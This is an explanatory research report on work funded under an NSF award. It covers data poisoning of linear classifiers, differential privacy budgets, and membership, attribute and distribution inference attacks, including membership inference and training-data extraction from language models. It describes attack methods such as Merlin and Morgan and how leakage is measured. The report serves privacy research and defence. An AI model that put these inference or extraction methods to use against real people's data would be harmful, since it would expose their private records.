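| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dog or fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
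| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns come from the theory. Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack exactly for a simple case, in which each class follows a one-dimensional Gaussian and poisoned points must lie between −u and u. The best attack puts all its points at the two ends of that range, with the wrong labels. A weak attack can only shift the boundary, but a strong enough one reverses the classifier's direction. With class averages two standard deviations apart, that would raise the error from 16% to 84%.

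Poisoning does less damage when the classes are far apart relative to their spread and the attacker has little room to place extreme points. For high-dimensional data, the theory gives only an upper bound on the damage. The measured ratios broadly follow the theory and explain the results better than the initial error does. Adult has by far the highest initial error but is hard to poison, while poisoning does severe damage on the filtered Enron data, where the initial error is almost zero. However, the ratios don't rank every dataset correctly, and Suya and colleagues describe the link as a correlation that cannot predict the size of the damage.

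The theory suggests that filtering out extreme training examples should help by restricting the attacker's options. On Enron, filtering helped only a little. The attack raised the error to 28.8% with the filter and 34.8% without it.

### Large neural networks

None of these poisoning theorems covers a large neural network. Its training loss is not convex, so training can end at many different models, depending on the random starting point and the order of the data. The lower bound assumes that training always finds the model with the lowest loss, and the convergence proof requires convexity. Both research groups ran some tests on neural networks, but the guarantees don't extend to them. A company therefore can't use these results to estimate how many poisoned documents would corrupt a language model.

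They may be relevant to a common shortcut, in which a developer trains a linear model on the features that an existing neural network extracts. When Suya and colleagues did this to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, better feature extractors separated the classes more clearly and poisoning did less damage. The existing network had been trained on clean data, though, so the result does not cover cases where an attacker has poisoned that data as well.

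Other researchers have worked on the wider problem. According to the 2023 paper, Yiwei Lu, Gautam Kamath and Yaoliang Yu used lessons from linear models to design stronger attacks on neural networks, and studied how hard it is to reach a chosen target model.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture (2022) covers any learning algorithm, but only attacks on a single chosen prediction. It proposes that the number of poisoned examples a dataset of N examples can tolerate is proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner would need to get that prediction right. Suya and colleagues object that the conjecture can overstate the power of attackers who only add data and aim to raise overall error, and that n is usually unknown.

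## Measuring what trained models reveal about their data

A model that resists evasion and poisoning can still leak private data. The UVA Security Research Group's page *Machine Learning Privacy* distinguishes data privacy, which protects sensitive records during training, from inference privacy, which limits what anyone can work out about those records from the finished model. The secure computation planned under award 1717950 provides only data privacy, but research under the award also measured what finished models leak.

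### Adding noise once

The award's method papers rely on differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Ignoring δ, one record can raise the probability by about 11% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 10, it can multiply the probability by about 22,000, so an outcome with a 0.01% chance without the record could be almost certain with it.

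*Distributed Learning without Distress*, a 2018 paper by Bargav Jayaraman, Lingxiao Wang, Evans and Quanquan Gu, combined this definition with secure multi-party computation in two ways. In the simpler one, each party trains its own model, and the secure computation combines the models and adds noise before revealing the result. In the other, the parties train one model together. At every step, the secure computation combines their gradients (the directions in which each party's data would adjust the model) and adds noise before releasing the update.

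Both versions need less noise because they add it after combining the parties' results. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size average their models. If each had to protect its own model first, each would add noise of size σ, and averaging the ten independent noise terms would leave about 0.32σ. Secure computation hides the separate models, so only the average needs protection. One patient's record affects only one hospital's model and moves the average a tenth as much, so adding noise of size 0.1σ once is enough.

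Another paper NSF lists under the award presents a private algorithm for sparse models, which use only a few of many available features. For linear regression, the algorithm matched the best known accuracy guarantee without the extra feature-selection step that earlier work needed.

### What a privacy budget buys

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), Jayaraman and Evans surveyed the privacy budgets that researchers had used. The 2018 method was among those that kept good accuracy at a small budget, ε = 0.5, but on tasks with only two classes. Harder tasks had needed much larger budgets. One early deep-learning system used a budget of 369,200 to classify handwritten digits, which is too large for the formal guarantee to mean anything.

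To see how much privacy is lost in practice with larger budgets, the researchers trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on two tasks with 100 classes each: CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and Purchase-100, a set of shopping records grouped by customer type. They trained each model on 10,000 records and added the noise to the gradients, using budgets from 0.01 to 1,000 with δ fixed at 0.00001.

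They then ran three attacks by other researchers:

- The shadow-model attack trains imitations of the target model and learns from them how a model's confidence differs between training records and other records.
- The loss attack calls a record a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss.
- The attribute attack tries every possible value for a missing detail of a record and picks the one whose loss is closest to that average.

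Jayaraman and Evans tested membership inference attacks on 10,000 records from the model's training data (members) and 10,000 that were not (non-members). They measured leakage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so an attack that identifies every member but also wrongly flags 30% of non-members scores 0.7.

Much of the study concerns how to count the privacy budget used across the many steps of training. Simple addition gives a total of 1 for 100 steps at ε = 0.01. Relaxed analyses can give a lower total because privacy losses over many steps tend to stay near their average. One of them, advanced composition, gives about 0.49 for the same 100 steps, with δ at 0.00001. A developer with a fixed total budget can therefore add less noise and get a more accurate model.

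Less noise also means more leakage. For the CIFAR-100 neural network at ε = 1,000, leakage under the shadow-model attack was 0.034 with simple addition and 0.277 with Rényi differential privacy, the relaxed version that gave the best accuracy. With logistic regression on the same images, the Rényi version at ε = 10 had about the same accuracy and leakage as simple addition at ε = 500, so a privacy budget is hard to interpret unless the developer also says how they counted it.

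According to the abstract in NSF's repository, the main finding is that there is "no way to obtain privacy for free". The revised paper instead leads with the gap between what theory guarantees and what attacks detect. An earlier theorem limits leakage to e^ε − 1, where ε is the privacy budget, but the highest possible leakage score is 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound when ε is above 0.69. The CIFAR-100 networks learned little until the budget reached about 100, yet measured leakage was fairly low for many models with budgets far above 0.69.

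Leakage is at least as high as an attack achieves in an experiment and no higher than the proven bound, which covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented.

The noise helped against the attacks in the study, even where the privacy guarantee was meaningless. Without noise, the loss attack correctly identified 7,716 members of the CIFAR-100 network's training set, and 94% of the records it flagged were members. With Rényi noise at ε = 1,000, an attacker who saw five separately trained models and selected only the records flagged in all five correctly identified 2,386 members, and 82% of the selected records were members. Logistic regression on CIFAR-100 hardly leaked even without noise, so differential privacy doesn't explain its low scores.

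The paper acknowledges support from two NSF grants, including award 1717950, and from Intel and Amazon. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) cites the paper and also concerns how much privacy noisy training provides in practice. The review *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) cites it too, but Evans co-wrote the review, so that citation is weak evidence of outside influence.

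### When members are rare

Half of the records in the 2019 tests were members. A real attacker may face much worse odds, for example when the training set is one hospital's patients in an outbreak and the candidates are everyone in the city. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, which appeared at a privacy conference in 2021, therefore measured precision, the share of accusations that are correct:

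precision = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and γ is the number of non-members per member. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 50% of members and wrongly labels 5% of non-members as members. Its precision is 91% at γ = 1 and 50% at γ = 10. The 2019 leakage score is 0.45 in both cases, so it does not reflect this drop in precision.

The loss attack does badly when members are rare because it can't avoid false alarms. On an enlarged version of the shopping data, about 959 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so at any usable threshold the attack wrongly labeled roughly a tenth of non-members as members.

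The group's Merlin attack instead adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the model's loss goes up. Training tends to leave members near a local minimum of the loss, so most small changes raise it. For a non-member, the loss should be about as likely to fall as to rise.

Morgan combines the two attacks. It identifies a record as training data only if the Merlin count is high and the loss is low but not extremely low. It excludes records with almost no loss because they will have a high Merlin count whether or not they were in the training data. The attacker sets all the thresholds on separate data, using a model trained the same way as the target.

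These are the highest precisions each attack reached on the shopping data, against models without privacy noise:

| Attack | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse everyone | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Loss attack | 73.0% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Shadow-model attack | 73.4% | 62.3% | 33.1% |
| Merlin | 93.4% | 84.0% | 69.7% |
| Morgan | 98.0% | 99.1% | 97.5% |

Morgan achieves its precision by flagging very few records as training data. At γ = 1 its leakage score was only 0.1%, or roughly ten of the 10,000 training records. Those ten people still lose privacy, which an average over all records would have hidden. The models were also easy to attack. The shopping model classified its training data perfectly but got only 71% of new records right, and the attacks exploit this kind of overfitting.

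Differential privacy reduced the risk but did not always remove it. With equal numbers of members and non-members, Morgan still averaged 95% precision at ε = 10, though the results varied a lot between runs. The best attack on a private model reached about 48% precision with two non-members per member (γ = 2) and about 17% with ten (γ = 10). Jayaraman and colleagues describe the private models as not vulnerable in these two cases, although 17% is almost twice the precision of labeling every record a member.

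The paper also tightened the theoretical limit on leakage. No attack on a model with ε = 1 can score above about 0.46. At ε = 10 the limit is above 0.999, so even the tighter limit guarantees almost no protection at large privacy budgets. Like the previous paper, it acknowledges award 1717950 and the second NSF grant.

### Inferring facts about a whole dataset

A model can reveal sensitive facts about its training data as a whole, as well as about single records. A company may not want competitors to learn what share of its customers are over 60, even if no customer can be identified. Jayaraman and Evans left attacks that infer such facts out of the 2019 study because these attacks had no general definition. Models are supposed to learn statistical properties of their data, so someone has to decide which properties count as a leak.

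Another paper in NSF's list for the award supplied a definition. It treats distribution inference as an attempt to tell two possible training distributions apart, and follows the pattern of an earlier definition of membership inference:

1. Choose two distributions, for example customers of whom 20% are over 60 and customers of whom 40% are.
2. Flip a coin to pick one, draw a training set from it, and train a model.
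3. Give the attacker the model and ask which distribution the data came from.

Anshuman Suri and Evans published *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* in July 2022, according to Evans's list of publications. Under the paper's definition of distribution inference, an attacker succeeds by guessing right more often than chance. The definition covers earlier attacks, which estimated the proportion of some type of record. It also covers the paper's new attack, which reveals the average number of connections per node in the graphs a model was trained on, such as social networks.

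Differential privacy gives no protection here, because it hides the effect of one record, while a change in the overall proportions involves many. The same problem affects some attacks on individuals. In a thesis summarised by the UVA Security Research Group, Jayaraman found that differential privacy could stop membership inference but not attribute inference, because an attacker can use the general pattern a model reveals to fill in a person's missing details. When attackers already know that pattern, existing attribute attacks do no better than statistical guesses made without the model.

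*Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2023) puts five privacy risks into this common format: membership inference, attribute inference, property inference, reconstruction of training data, and the distinguishing task behind differential privacy. For every ordered pair of risks, the paper proves either that protection against the first implies protection against the second or that no such general rule exists. It also shows that one scenario treated in the literature as a form of membership inference is a mixture of membership and property inference. Evans and Suri wrote the paper with researchers at Microsoft, and NSF does not list it under the 2017 award.

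### Membership in language models

That mixture was a serious problem in tests on language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, so the researchers knew which passages were members. They scored each attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

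No attack on the main set of models scored above 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub, where the best reached 0.72. On Wikipedia, the best result against the largest model was 0.58. Duan and colleagues offer several reasons:

- Language models see a huge amount of text. Attacks on one series of saved models improved early in training and then got worse as the model saw more data.
- Developers usually train on each text about once. In a separate set of models, attacks became steadily more successful as the number of passes over the data rose.
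- Non-members share a lot of wording with members. In the average Wikipedia test passage, over 30% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

To test the effect of shared wording, they kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap. The loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.52 to 0.67. This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of shared wording, because the filter also makes the non-members a different kind of text. GitHub fits the explanation poorly because it has both the highest overlap and the highest attack scores of the sources reported.

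The same effect may explain why other researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7. They took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. When Duan and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards, the best attack's AUC on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. An attack can score well on such a test by recognizing newer topics and vocabulary, without detecting membership. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether the dates explained the whole difference.

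The UVA Security Research Group says that success on such a test is evidence of distribution inference, but not necessarily of membership inference. Suri and Pratyush Maini later questioned the results of a membership inference paper that had won a best-paper award at EMNLP 2024, a major language-processing conference.

Even a fair test may measure the wrong thing. Duan and colleagues changed one random token (a word or part of a word) in each training passage. At a threshold where the best attack wrongly flagged 10% of true non-members, it flagged fewer than 1% of the altered passages. Not flagging them is formally correct, since the altered text was never in the training data, but the passages still contain almost all the sensitive information.

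The paper acknowledges Virginia's CTML award and the ACTION institute, along with defence and intelligence funding. It does not mention award 1717950, although the paper's subject is much closer to that award than to the centre's plan.

### Stronger attacks and better tests

Duan and colleagues did not test the strongest known attacks, which compare the target with many reference models and need too much compute to run on most language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran such an attack on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack could succeed, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The near-chance results of 2024 were therefore only partly due to weak attacks.

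Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* by combining weak signals from many paragraphs. They argue that attacks work when the tester has several documents. This could help a publisher who suspects that a developer trained on its whole archive, but it is much less useful to a person worried about one email.

The dispute over test sets has also led to a proposed fix. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) define memorisation as the effect of adding a record to the training set. Retraining a model many times, with and without randomly chosen records, measures this effect in the way a randomised trial measures the effect of a drug. Testing a finished model on older members and newer non-members is more like an observational study, in which the treated and untreated patients differed from the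 start. The paper's estimators correct for those differences and gave reliable measurements without retraining in experiments that included language models.

The correction requires every kind of text in the test to have had some chance of being in the training data and some chance of being left out. An article about an event after the training cutoff could not have been in the data, so careful statistics can't fully replace a well-chosen test set.

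### Why low membership risk does not prevent extraction

The more obvious danger with a language model is that it will output its training data word for word. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) prove in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that neither differential privacy nor the poor performance of membership attacks is enough to rule this out, although developers often treat either one as evidence that it won't happen.

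Membership inference depends on a ratio: how much likelier the model is to produce a text than it would be without that text in its training data. Extraction depends only on how likely the model is to produce it. Call the probability with the training data p₁ and the probability from general knowledge of language p₀. An earlier theorem says that under differential privacy

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

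In the strictest setting, where ε and δ are both zero, the limit is p₀. A famous passage from a copyrighted novel may have a high p₀ because many other pages quote it, so a model could reproduce it without violating the guarantee.

Text can also be hard to extract even when its membership is easy to detect in principle. If a line from a private email has a p₀ of one in a trillion and a p₁ of one in a million, the ratio is a million, which is a strong sign of membership. But someone who keeps sending the same prompt would need about a million tries to see the line.

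Liu and colleagues therefore measure the number of tries directly. A model service is (l, b)-inextractable if every attacker limited to sending it queries needs at least 2^b queries, on average, to extract any protected sequence of l tokens. Extracting the email line with that prompt would take about 2^20 tries, so b could be at most about 20.

Liu and colleagues estimate the risk from the rank of each correct token in the model's predictions. A token in third place can't have more than a one-in-three chance, since two others are at least as likely. If the correct tokens in a four-token sequence rank first, first, third and second, the chance of producing the sequence from that prompt is at most one in six. Changing the usual sampling settings doesn't alter these limits, whereas many earlier measurements depended on a particular setting. They call the estimate an empirical upper bound, so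 it is weaker than a proof about every possible prompt.

Differential privacy can still help against extraction despite this result. Jayaraman's thesis describes attacks that recovered email addresses and passwords from language models, and reports that differential privacy could stop them. A good password has a tiny p₀, so limiting the ratio p₁/p₀ also keeps p₁ small, at least for modest privacy budgets. This protection fails for text that is already widely known, where the concern is usually copyright rather than secrecy.

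The extraction paper continues research that began under the 2017 award, but it appeared more than two years after the last of Virginia's three awards was scheduled to end.
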